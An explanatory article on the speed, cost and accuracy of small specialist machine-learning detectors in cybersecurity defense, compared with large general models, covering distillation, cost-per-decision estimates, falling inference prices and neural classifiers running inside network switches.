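# Speed and cost advantages of small specialist AI models in defense

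## The case for small defensive models everywhere

In computer security, a specialist model is a machine-learning model, usually small, trained to make one narrow judgment, such as whether a file is malware or whether a web address leads to a fraudulent page. A general model, such as the large language model behind a commercial chatbot, can do any of those jobs along with translation and programming, but it costs far more to run. Security companies have used specialist models for years in firewalls, email filters and laptops, where they often process billions of events a day, according to *Small world*, an article from the British security company Sophos. Some argue that because a specialist makes each judgment so cheaply and quickly, defenders can put one at nearly every point where an attacker might try to get in, and so cover more ground than even a very capable attacker can search.

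### Specialist and general models

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. Inference means running the trained model on a new input. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation needed for one judgment therefore depends on the model's size and on how many tokens it processes before it answers.

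Latency is the time between receiving an event and giving a judgment on it. Throughput is the number of judgments a system gives in a set time, and good throughput can hide poor latency. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small Cisco models that search a program's source code for files containing a given type of flaw. The 3-billion-parameter version completed 500 searches in about fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, or under two seconds per search on average. But the test ran sixteen searches in parallel, so a single search would have taken closer to half a minute. The two-second figure is the useful one for an overnight scan, while the half-minute figure matters when someone is waiting for a web page to open.

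Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries web traffic for other sites, uses two models to detect malicious scripts among the small programs that web pages load into visitors' browsers. One bad script can copy card numbers from a checkout page that otherwise works normally. The specialist model is a graph neural network, which takes a web of connected items as its input. Software first converts each script into a tree showing its logical structure, and the network classifies the script by the shape of the tree, so renaming the variables or scrambling the text does little to disguise the code. This model examines every script, 3.5 billion a day, or about 40,000 a second on average. It cannot process an email or explain its classifications. The general model, gpt-oss-120b, is an open language model from OpenAI with roughly 120 billion parameters. It rechecks only the scripts that the specialist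 has flagged, using broad knowledge of how programmers write for the web.

In this field, "small" can mean a few million parameters or several billion. One website classifier that Sophos tested has just over 3 million parameters, about 238 times fewer than the large model that labelled much of its training data. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to IBM models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, which match or beat various leading general models on tests of security knowledge. Detectors are easiest to put everywhere when they have a few million parameters, but many of the favourable comparisons with leading general models involve specialists a thousand times that size. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the tiny model's running costs with the larger models' test scores.

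### Counting hits and misses

The attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to get in or do harm, such as open network ports, inboxes, scripts on a web page, and employees who reset passwords over the phone. A probe is one attempt against one of those points. Coverage is the share of the attack surface, or of the events on it, that a detector examines.

Three more numbers measure how well the detector classifies what it examines. In an invented example, a company receives 12,500 emails in a day and its detector examines 10,000 of them, a coverage of 80%. Of the emails examined, 100 are attacks.

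| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of examined attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are attacks, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. The detector therefore raises more false alarms than correct ones, and the proportion of false alarms grows as attacks get rarer. Incomplete coverage also lets attacks through. If the 2,500 unexamined emails contain attacks at the same rate, there are 25 more of them, and the detector has caught 90 of 125, or 72%.

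A detector can get high recall, meaning it misses few flaws, just by flagging everything. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports results close to that. It tested whether models could tell if a function, a short unit of a program, contained a flaw. On C code, four of six leading general models caught at least 95% of the flawed functions, but at most 58% of the functions they flagged were flawed.

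### The argument in five premises

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that defenders can run cheap models over everything instead of rationing one expensive model and hoping it looks in the right places. Its author, Stanislav Fort, founded the AI security company Aisle. He wrote the essay just after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a large general model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" will find more bugs than a brilliant one who has to guess where to search. He was writing about flaws in source code, and extending his argument to defense in general requires five premises.

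1. A specialist model decides faster and more cheaply than a general model. This fails if general models become so cheap and quick that the difference no longer affects where a defender can use them.
2. The saving allows defenders to put detectors at every point that matters. This fails if some of those points cannot hold a detector, or if the defender does not know they exist.
3. Attackers must pass those points, and being caught costs them something. A route around the detectors would defeat this premise, and so would free retries from a fresh address each time.
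4. The alarms are accurate enough to act on. This fails if false alarms are so common that staff stop reading them or switch off automatic blocking.
5. The attacker cannot find and exploit a weakness that the detectors share. A single disguise that gets past every copy of the same model would defeat it.

If all five conditions hold, defenders cover more than an attacker can probe with a general model.

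In the function-judging test, the specialist used an average of 218 tokens per verdict, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet used 3,961. The specialist took 2.3 seconds, about ten times faster than OpenAI's Codex and thirty times faster than Claude, according to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* The specialist's developers ran the comparison themselves. The time comparison is less reliable than the token comparison because their model ran on a dedicated high-end processor, while its rivals answered through commercial interfaces that may add delays.

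Low cost alone does not favor defenders, since attackers can rent cheap models too. The best candidate for a defensive advantage is the difference between the two sides' tasks. A detector has one task that its developers chose in advance, while an intruder has to complete many steps in a partly unknown environment. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, reports a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The same attack would have taken a skilled professional about 20 hours. That is a serious capability, but the attack requires a long sequence of actions, and each one that a detector monitors is another chance to catch the intruder.

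The value of those extra chances depends on the fifth premise. The comparison to a thousand detectives is misleading here because copies of one model have the same parameters and, unlike human detectives, make the same mistakes on the same inputs. An attacker who finds a gap in one copy has therefore found it in all of them. Copying one detector everywhere is the cheapest way to satisfy the second premise, but it makes the fifth harder to satisfy.

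The second premise is also in tension with the fourth. At a fixed false-positive rate, a defender who examines twice as many harmless events gets twice as many false alarms, and cheap inference doesn't reduce the work of the person who has to read them. Fort ran into a similar problem when testing eight inexpensive models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. All eight recognized a serious FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. After a reader asked about the repaired code, Fort gave six of the models the corrected function three times each. One model cleared it every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort had also isolated the relevant function and explained its context, so the models never had to find it. Since these were general and programming models, the test supports the case for inexpensive models more than the case for specialized ones.

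### Drexler's bounded services

The broader idea of using many bounded systems in place of one general agent goes back to K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the discussion of advanced AI at the time pictured a single self-improving agent with its own goals. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would develop new services, and together they could do whatever the general agent could do.

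Part of the case for small specialist models is that they can learn unrelated fields in parallel. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have so little in common that merging the daily work of the two would gain almost nothing. Drexler points to a translation system in which small sub-networks, chosen from a pool of thousands, came to specialize in different features of text without being assigned roles. Drexler's report also recommends training task specialists, and using distillation (training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one), to limit what an AI system knows and can do. It recommends these methods for control rather than to reduce costs.

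A model with a bounded task can still be large. A good translator needs to know some history, chemistry and sport, and Drexler argues that a translation system could have enormous knowledge of the world and still only translate. By that standard, a very large model that only inspects network traffic would count as a bounded service.

In the report, Drexler argues that the world could live alongside dangerous AI agents if it prepared well by running design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, deploying security services before the threat arrives, and using continuing surveillance and enforcement to keep untrusted parties from building up dangerous physical capabilities. The defenders' advantage would come from a head start and far greater resources, rather than from cheap detectors at every point. Drexler does distinguish tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles,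 where speed is often critical, from strategy, where the quality of the decision counts for more. He also acknowledges that AI services would help bad actors as well as those trying to detect them. The five-premise argument adds its own economic claims to Drexler's division of labor.

### What large general models offer defenders

The opposing view is that the hard part of defense is catching what no detector was trained to catch. Security Boulevard's *The Promise and the Gap* (2026) contrasts earlier machine-learning tools, which classified, detected and prioritized, with the newest language models, which reason across code, configurations, vulnerabilities and attack paths. For example, an employee account might log in from a new city, set up a rule forwarding its mail, and download a large folder. Three separate detectors might each pass one event as ordinary, but a model that can read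 all three records together has a chance of recognizing a stolen account.

The other half of the objection is that specialist models handle novel cases poorly. When Sophos used GPT-4 to generate seven fake online shops, each with a counterfeit Facebook login page, the company's production classifier confidently scored every login page as harmless. The same classifier was about 98% accurate on 2.9 million ordinary pages. The generated pages were unlike anything in its training data, and further training on a few of them raised its scores on the others. Sophos did not report whether a general model would have caught the pages unprompted, so the test doesn't show that one would have done better. Cloudflare has evidence that a general model can help with unfamiliar cases. Legitimate advertising code and bot checks often look as tangled as malware and come in more varieties than any training set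 can hold. Adding a general model's second opinion cut false positives from about 0.3% of analyzed traffic to about 0.1%.

Larger models also do better at work that takes many steps. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter security specialist that solved 21.1% of the subtasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, up from 7.6% before the specialized training. Mistral Large 4, a general model with a trillion parameters, solved 54.4%. The largest model in the same specialist series reached 56.1%, so specialization still helped at that size. In the code-search test by Vijay and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter specialist nearly tied OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overall, scoring 0.223 against 0.229 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.5 pulled ahead on codebases above 10 megabytes, which made up 223 of the 500 tasks.

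Large models have also produced results in the field. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites Anthropic's count from Project Glasswing, in which partner companies used Mythos Preview on their own software and found over ten thousand flaws, hundreds of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, but if the count is roughly right, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to confirming and repairing them, and a cheaper model for finding flaws would not speed up that work.

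Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* describes how high token prices and changing US government restrictions shut small and medium-sized firms out of the most advanced systems. It also reports that Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, widely used networking software, while Mythos Preview found one. Aisle's system combines commercial models with open ones trained on the company's own expertise, so the result supports using a well-built combination but doesn't show how much the small models contributed.

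Defenders can also use large models occasionally to train small ones. Sophos used a large model's outputs to train a small model to distinguish ordinary computer commands from attacks that use a machine's own legitimate programs. The small model caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the model it was meant to replace, and the large model did not have to run on any customer's machine.

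## What one decision costs

A neural network reaches a judgment through a long run of multiplications and additions, and a small model performs far fewer of them than a large one. In a typical language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations per decision ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

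A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. Some large models split their parameters into groups and use only a few groups at a time, so their total size overstates the compute they need to run.

A specialist with 4 million parameters would need about 400 million operations to read a 50-token web address and output a single label. A general model with 100 billion active parameters that read the same address and wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would need about 410 trillion, roughly a million times as many. The general model's size accounts for a factor of 25,000, and its reasoning for a further factor of 41.

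A defender can remove most of that 41 by asking the general model for a one-word answer, though this may reduce accuracy. In the function-judging test described earlier, Claude Sonnet used about 18 times as many tokens per verdict as the specialist, a ratio that doesn't account for model size. The rule of thumb also understates the reasoning model's disadvantage. A language model reads its input tokens together but writes its answer one token at a time, and the processor must fetch the active parameters from memory again for each new token.

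### From operations to dollars

Defenders rent or buy machines, so the practical formula is

cost per decision = hardware price per hour ÷ decisions per hour

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, timed classifiers that screen the prompts people send to chatbots. A specialist version of Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, took 48.5 milliseconds per prompt, or about 74,000 prompts an hour when handled one at a time. Renting a machine with a graphics processor costs $1.006 an hour, so a million decisions cost about $13.54. The cheapest classifier was a support vector machine, a much older method that adds up learned weights for the words and word pairs in a text. It took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on ordinary processors, on a machine that rented for 20 cents an hour. The paper lists its cost as $0.17 per million decisions,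 but that time and rental price give $0.19.

Parameter count is a poor guide to price in this setting. A neural network with 130 million parameters cost $6.80 per million decisions, about half as much as Gemma, though it has only about a fifteenth of the parameters. A graphics processor that answers one prompt at a time probably spends much of each request on fixed overheads and leaves most of its capacity idle. Grouping requests into batches, as busy services do, would lower both prices and might widen the gap between them. Without a graphics processor, the same network took 1.7 seconds per prompt, at an estimated $336 per million decisions.

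All these prices are rough. Majhi and colleagues timed the models on more powerful machines than the ones they priced, so the real cost on the cheaper machines is probably higher. The formula also assumes that the machine is never idle. A detector kept ready for peak traffic but unused four-fifths of the time costs five times as much per decision as the formula gives.

Most users of general models pay by the token instead. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token judgment costs one cent. Claude Sonnet averaged about 4,000 tokens per judgment in that test, which would cost four cents.

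### The bill for 350 billion scans

Google Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android phones, scans over 350 billion apps a day, according to Google (2026). That is about 4 million scans a second. The figure counts every scan, so an app on a million phones can add a million to it each day.

The table below applies four prices to that volume. The $400 price is the estimated cost in mid-2026 of using a cheap general model to answer a million questions from a graduate-level science exam, or 0.04 cents per question. The estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI.

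| Judge | Price per million decisions | Bill per day | Bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $0.17 | $60,000 | $22 million |
| Specialist with 2 billion parameters | $13.54 | $4.7 million | $1.7 billion |
| Cheap general model | $400 | $140 million | $51 billion |
| General model at one cent per decision | $10,000 | $3.5 billion | $1.3 trillion |

This is an illustration, and Google's real bill could be very different. The two lowest prices are for classifiers that read short texts, while an app can contain thousands of files. Many real scans are also probably lookups, in which the scanner computes a fingerprint of the app and checks it against a list of apps already judged. Google doesn't say what share of scans are lookups.

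Lookups also weaken the case for a small model here, because a defender who can judge each app once and share the verdict with every phone can afford to use an expensive model. Google kept 1.75 million policy-violating apps off its store in 2025, and spending a dollar on general-model time for each would have cost $1.75 million for the year.

Cheap decisions matter more where events seldom repeat, as with emails or the commands that people and programs type into a computer. Gelman and Bergeron report in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* that Sophos receives about 50 million unique command lines a day. Judging them all would cost $8.50 a day at the lowest price in the table, $20,000 at the cheap general model's price and $500,000 at one cent each. A large security company might well pay the $20,000 if the general model caught noticeably more attacks. At this volume, the cost premise clearly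 holds against an expensive reasoning model but is less certain against a cheap general one.

### How a small model keeps its accuracy

A small model trained only on the labels a company already has will often do worse than a large one. Distillation narrows the difference by training the small model to imitate the large one.

In ordinary training, each example comes with a hard label, a single answer such as "malicious". A teacher can supply more than that. It gives each possible label *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

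$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is called the temperature. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature moves probability from the top answer to the others. For example, a teacher that sorts websites by subject might score an online wine shop 4 for shopping, 2 for alcohol and 0 for business. At *T* = 1, shopping gets about 87% and alcohol 12%. At *T* = 2, shopping gets 67%, alcohol 24% and business 9%. The student can now learn that alcohol was a reasonable second choice, which it couldn't learn from the label "shopping" alone.

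Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the method in 2015. Training adjusts the student to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the usual distillation loss has one term for the hard label and one for the teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big)$$

Here *y* is the hard label, *p* the teacher's probabilities and *q* the student's. *H* is the cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which grows as the student gives less probability to the answers that are likely under the target. With a hard label, the penalty is about 0.1 if the student gave the right answer a 90% chance and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's influence. The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which shrinks the teacher term's effect on the student's parameters.

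A high α helps when the hard labels are unreliable. Sophos had that problem with its command-line classifier, which looks for attackers using a machine's own legitimate programs, because many of the labels came from automated signals and some were wrong. In the remedy Sophos describes, a large model learns general patterns from unlabelled data, then learns the specific task from a small set labelled by expert analysts. The large model's probabilities then guide the student through the large, noisy set. The evidence for the gain is fairly limited. Gallagher reports in *SophosAI team presents three papers on AI applied to cybersecurity at CAMLIS* that the work appeared in a conference poster session in October 2024, and Sophos published the comparison with its old model as a bar chart.

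*Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect small models to do well on this kind of input. According to the paper, when attackers scramble a command to hide its purpose, they change its structure so much that a language model easily recognizes the scrambling, so a smaller model can handle high volumes without losing accuracy.

*Web Content Filtering Through Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, the full paper behind Sophos's web-address classifier, gives much better evidence. Vörös, Bergeron and Berlin set out to sort websites into 30 subjects, such as gambling or weapons, from the address alone. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model, T5 Large, on 10,000 labelled addresses. They then used T5 to label 10 million addresses that no human-written rule covered, and trained the small models on those labels. Each label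 contained only T5's top answer, not its softened probabilities.

The test that matters used websites whose domains had not appeared in training:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with rule-based labels | Accuracy with the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eXpose | 3.3 million | 31.5% | 45.0% |
| BERTiny | 4.4 million | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| URLTran | 110 million | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| T5 Large (the teacher) | 770 million | 46.3% | – |

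The smallest student, about 238 times smaller than its teacher by Sophos's count, scored within 1.3 percentage points of it. Most of the improvement came from better training data, since the model stayed the same size. A more conventional test would have hidden this improvement, because a few million parameters are enough to memorize common sites. When the test included familiar domains such as Google's, eXpose scored about 93% even without the teacher's help.

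An accuracy of 45% is well above the roughly 3% that chance would give if the 30 subjects were equally common, and some of the errors are debatable. The teacher labeled one wine shop as shopping when the official answer was alcohol. Other addresses were strings of letters and digits that gave no clue to their subject.

The result has limits as evidence for defense. Sorting websites by subject is a different problem from spotting attacks, because the owner of a gambling site usually has no reason to disguise its address. The teacher was also small by 2026 standards, because the researchers didn't have the budget for a larger one. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny model can match a medium-sized one on a narrow task, but not whether it could match a leading general model. Still, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored slightly below T5 Large on the same test, so extra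 size may add little when the model has only a short address to read.

Large models can also write training examples that a company has never collected. Sophos did this with the fake login pages described earlier. The extra training did not reduce accuracy on real pages, which went from 97.7% to 97.9%.

### Labels, updates and people

The hardware formula leaves out the cost of making the detector and of dealing with its alarms. A fuller version is

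total cost per decision = running cost + (fixed costs ÷ number of decisions) + (alarms per decision × cost of handling one alarm)

Suppose a company pays a general model one cent for each of 10 million training labels, a total of $100,000, and replaces the detector after a year. If the detector makes a billion decisions a day, the labels add only 27 cents per million decisions, though that is still more than the cost of running the support vector machine. If it makes only a million decisions a day, the labels add $274 per million, and a cheap general model that costs $400 per million and needs no special training starts to look competitive. Specialist models therefore benefit security vendors, who can spread the cost of training over thousands of customers, much more than a single firm with an unusual task.

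Software and attacks both change, so the cost of training recurs. Gelman and Bergeron tested one way to keep the training data current, running it daily through January 2025. Sophos's existing data contained plenty of common harmless commands but few unusual ones, so the classifier tended to mistake those for attacks. Three statistical methods picked out the unusual commands from each day's 50 million, and software removed near-duplicates. A general model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the rest as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a full week of its work and found that its "harmless" labels were almost always right.

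The researchers added the newly labelled harmless commands to the training set and tested the classifier on cases from real incident investigations. The chance that it ranked a random attack above a random harmless command rose from 0.61 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork. A cheaper version, which sampled 4 million commands a day, reached 0.81. When the researchers started from a simpler training set, the full version raised the score from 0.71 to 0.77, but the cheaper one barely changed it.

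The analysts who review alerts can easily cost more than everything else combined. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about what Cloudflare reached after adding a general model as a second check, a million decisions produce about 1,000 false alarms if nearly all the events are harmless. An analyst who costs $60 an hour and spends one minute on each would add $1,000, almost 6,000 times the cost of running the support vector machine. Under those assumptions, a general model at $400 per million decisions would pay for itself if it cut the false alarms in half. Automatic blocking saves the analyst's time but shifts the burden to people whose harmless emails or payments are blocked.

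### How long the price gap will last

General models are getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on the graduate-level science exam for about 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls at an annual rate of about 75-fold when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use.

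Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall at about 70% a year, or a little over threefold, for a given level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found the smallest fall, about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no clear fall in the last seven months.

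The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu tracks list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability, which misses the savings when a model gets the same answer with fewer tokens. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but the data covered too few models to test Epoch's figure. Roodman and Bye's measure is closer to the situation of a defender who wants the cheapest general model that can handle a fixed job.

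The table below shows how long a general model's price would take to fall from $400 per million decisions today to the current prices of the two specialists, if the specialists got no cheaper and each rate of decline held steady.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years to reach $13.54 | Years to reach $0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3-fold | 2.8 | 6.4 |
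| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 6.6 | 15 |

Specialists will get cheaper too, though perhaps not as fast. Both kinds of model benefit from better chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the 2016 P100. That is about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years, a small part of a 13-fold fall. Most of the rest must come from better models, better software and competition. Specialists share some of those gains, since a better teacher produces a better student, but a support vector machine that already runs in three milliseconds can't get much cheaper to run, so the ratio of general to specialist prices will probably shrink. Total cost matters more than that ratio for deciding where to put a detector. After two years at Epoch's rate, a general model could make 350 billion decisions for about $830,000 a day, less than the cost of the 2-billion-parameter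 specialist in the earlier table.

Defenders only get these savings if they keep switching models. Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes two heavily used models whose prices rose after a promotional launch. Each switch means testing the detector again, because the new model may make different mistakes. A lower price per token also doesn't always mean a lower price per decision. In early 2025, competition from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 helped push the per-token price of reasoning models from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half the price of ordinary models within two quarters, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The reasoning models still used many more tokens per task.

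Attackers and defenders buy inference from the same market, and a lower price mainly helps whichever side was short of it. If the model time for one attempted break-in costs a dollar today, a 13-fold fall in price lets an attacker make 13 attempts for the same dollar next year. A defender who can afford to examine only a tenth of all events gains just as much, because the same budget would then cover all of them. But a defender who already examines every event for $0.17 per million saves a few cents and gains no coverage.

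## Running detectors in network switches and on phones

Speed and privacy, as well as price, limit where a defender can put a detector. A network switch can't hold up traffic while a distant data center checks each packet, and people may not want a company's servers processing their phone calls. In both cases the model has to run on the device itself, which limits how much information it can use before it answers.

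### A new packet every 6.7 nanoseconds

Computers send data over a network in packets. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes (672 bits) on the link, including the compulsory gap between packets. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can deliver one every 6.7 nanoseconds, or nearly 150 million a second. About 500,000 such packets could arrive in the 3.4 milliseconds that the support vector machine described earlier took to classify one prompt.

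A detector works at line rate if it keeps pace with the link. It can spend more than 6.7 nanoseconds on each packet because a switch chip works like an assembly line, with each packet moving through a series of stages while others follow behind it. But each stage must be ready for the next packet within nanoseconds, so it can only do very simple operations.

Owners of a programmable switch can write their own rules for each stage of packet processing. Singh, Acharya and Kwon (2025) report in *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* that these switches process packets about 100 times faster than a typical processor. They estimate that an industrial-scale switch costs $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $1 million to $10 million for the proprietary equipment traditionally used to filter out floods of junk traffic.

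Much of the research uses Intel's Tofino chips. Each pipeline in the first version has 12 stages, 120 megabits of SRAM and 6.2 megabits of TCAM, according to *Brain-on-Switch* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2024). SRAM is ordinary fast memory, which the chip can search for an exact value. TCAM can also search for patterns in which some bits may be either 0 or 1, but it needs about six times as much silicon. The chip can add, subtract and shift bits, but it can't multiply, divide or handle fractions, so a neural network, which consists largely of multiplications, can't run on it in its usual form. A program can also access each stored value only once per packet.

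### Turning a decision tree into a table

The chip in a network switch is good at looking things up in tables. It compares parts of a packet with the rows of a table and carries out the action in the matching row. A decision tree converts easily to this format because it only compares values with thresholds.

A hypothetical decision tree passes any packet shorter than 128 bytes and flags any other packet whose "time to live" is below 64. This header field limits how many more routers may forward the packet. In the table below, x stands for a bit that can be 0 or 1, and the switch uses the first row that matches.

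| Packet length (11 bits) | Time to live (8 bits) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0000xxxxxxx | xxxxxxxx | Harmless |
| xxxxxxxxxxx | 00xxxxxx | Suspicious |
| xxxxxxxxxxx | xxxxxxxx | Harmless |

Three rows cover all 524,288 combinations of the two fields, and the switch needs no arithmetic to use them.

Such a tree is limited because a single packet reveals little. In *SPLIDT*, Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues (2025) used three sets of recorded traffic to test trees that classify each packet separately. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.41, 0.56 and 0.59 out of 1. Trees that could use every feature of the traffic scored nearly twice as high.

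The remedy is to classify each flow, meaning all the packets in one connection. The switch then has to store data about every open flow, which quickly uses up its memory. On the first Tofino chip, storing four values per flow fills a stage at 65,000 flows, leaving no room there for the model.

SPLIDT saves memory by dividing the tree into parts and collecting only the features that the current part needs. One dataset had 41 features, but each part needed fewer than four on average. When a flow moves to the next part, the switch sends a small control packet back through the pipeline to reassign the memory. This allowed the tree to use up to five times as many features as earlier designs, with control packets using at most 50 megabits a second. But SPLIDT relies on data-center protocols that include a flow's size in the packet header to determine where to divide each flow.

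### Brain-on-Switch

In 2024, Yan and colleagues presented what they describe as the first neural network to analyze traffic at line rate on such a switch. The network receives only two numbers for each packet, its length and the delay since the previous one, and learns which sequences matter, so nobody has to choose features such as average packet length.

Brain-on-Switch forces every activation (a number that one layer of a neural network passes to the next) to be either +1 or −1, so each layer receives a short string of bits and produces another. Before the model is installed, Brain-on-Switch computes each layer's output for every possible input and stores the results in a table. The switch then runs a layer by looking up one row. Because all the multiplication happens beforehand, the network's parameters can keep their full precision.

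The cost is the size of the table. A layer with *n* input bits needs

$$\text{rows} = 2^n$$

Each added input bit doubles the number of rows in the table and the space their answers take up. Ten input bits need 1,024 rows. If each row holds a 9-bit answer, the answers take up about 9,200 bits, a tiny part of the chip's memory. Twenty input bits need 1,048,576 rows, and the answers take up 9.4 million bits. That is nearly all the SRAM in one of the 12 stages, before counting the space for the inputs.

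The network is recurrent, so it keeps a running summary of the packets so far and updates it with each new one. The summary is only 5 to 9 bits long, depending on the task. Updating it in the normal way would take two memory accesses, one to read the old summary and one to write the new one, but the switch allows only one. The switch instead stores a short code for each of the last seven packets. When the eighth arrives, the switch runs the network on all eight in order, using tables in successive stages. The window then slides forward by one packet, from packets 1–8 to packets 2–9, and the process repeats, so a network with a fixed number of steps can follow a flow of any length.

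Each window produces a probability for every class of traffic. The switch adds these up as the flow continues, starting afresh every 128 packets, and picks the class with the largest total. Even finding the largest number is hard on this chip. A table of every combination of three 16-bit numbers would need about 280 trillion rows. Yan and colleagues noticed that once one number is ahead in its leading digits, the remaining digits of the smaller numbers don't matter, so wildcards can replace them. For *n* numbers of *m* bits each, their table needs

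$$\text{rows} = n\,m^{\,n-1}$$

which comes to 768 rows for three 16-bit numbers.

The totals also indicate the network's confidence. If the winning class's average probability falls below a threshold, the switch counts the packet as ambiguous. After enough ambiguous packets, it sends the flow to a nearby server with a graphics processor. The server runs a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on up to 320 bytes from each of five packets. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds so that at most 5% of flows go to the server.

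The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the classes in each task, at a load of 2,000 new flows a second. The third system makes the parameters binary as well as the activations.

| Task | Brain-on-Switch | Decision trees | Fully binary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the use of encrypted VPN traffic | 0.925 | 0.784 | 0.567 |
| Identify the type of botnet attack | 0.974 | 0.782 | 0.542 |
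| Identify what a smart device is doing | 0.925 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| Identify a file-sharing program | 0.937 | 0.866 | 0.755 |

These are large improvements, but none of the four tasks required the model to separate attacks from harmless traffic. Even the botnet data contained only attacks, which the model sorted into types such as key logging and network scanning. The scores therefore show that the switch can recognize patterns in traffic, but not how many false alarms it would raise as a detector.

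The speed also has exceptions. The neural network does not classify the first seven packets of a flow, so a very short attack could be over before classification starts. When the switch has no memory left for a new flow, it falls back on a simple decision tree that looks at one packet at a time. This happened to between 1% and 5% of flows at normal load. A packet that needs the transformer can wait up to two seconds with fewer than 4,096 flows at the server and 10 million packets arriving each second. Later packets in the same flow pass through in under a millisecond.

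### A second chip beside the switch

*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shortened that wait by attaching an FPGA, a chip engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, directly to a Tofino 2 switch chip. Unlike the switch chip, the FPGA can multiply, so it can run a conventional neural network with 8-bit numbers.

The switch records the length and timing of recent packets in each flow and sends them to a neural network on the FPGA. Until the result comes back, a small decision tree on the switch provisionally classifies each packet. The switch then stores the neural network's result and applies it to the rest of the flow, for example by slowing or isolating malicious traffic. Inference takes 1.2 microseconds on average, and moving the data adds at most 3 microseconds. An earlier system that sent its data to an ordinary processor took about 3.6 milliseconds in total.

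A full link can deliver several hundred of the smallest packets in a few microseconds, so the provisional tree matters. The FPGA also can't handle every packet. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a network carries a billion packets a second and the FPGA accepts data on 75 million, or about one in 13. The switch gives each flow a chance of access that depends on how long it has waited and how many packets it has sent since its last turn. Otherwise a few busy flows could take most of the capacity.

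On VPN traffic, FENIX scored 0.892, against 0.863 for the on-switch network from Brain-on-Switch. Gao and colleagues also tested a mixture of malware and ordinary programs, which is closer to a detector's real job. They report 0.907 for their best packet-level model and 0.814 for Brain-on-Switch. However, the precision and recall they list for each class give FENIX an average of only about 0.82. The same calculation reproduces the reported Brain-on-Switch score, so the real advantage on malware may be about 0.01.

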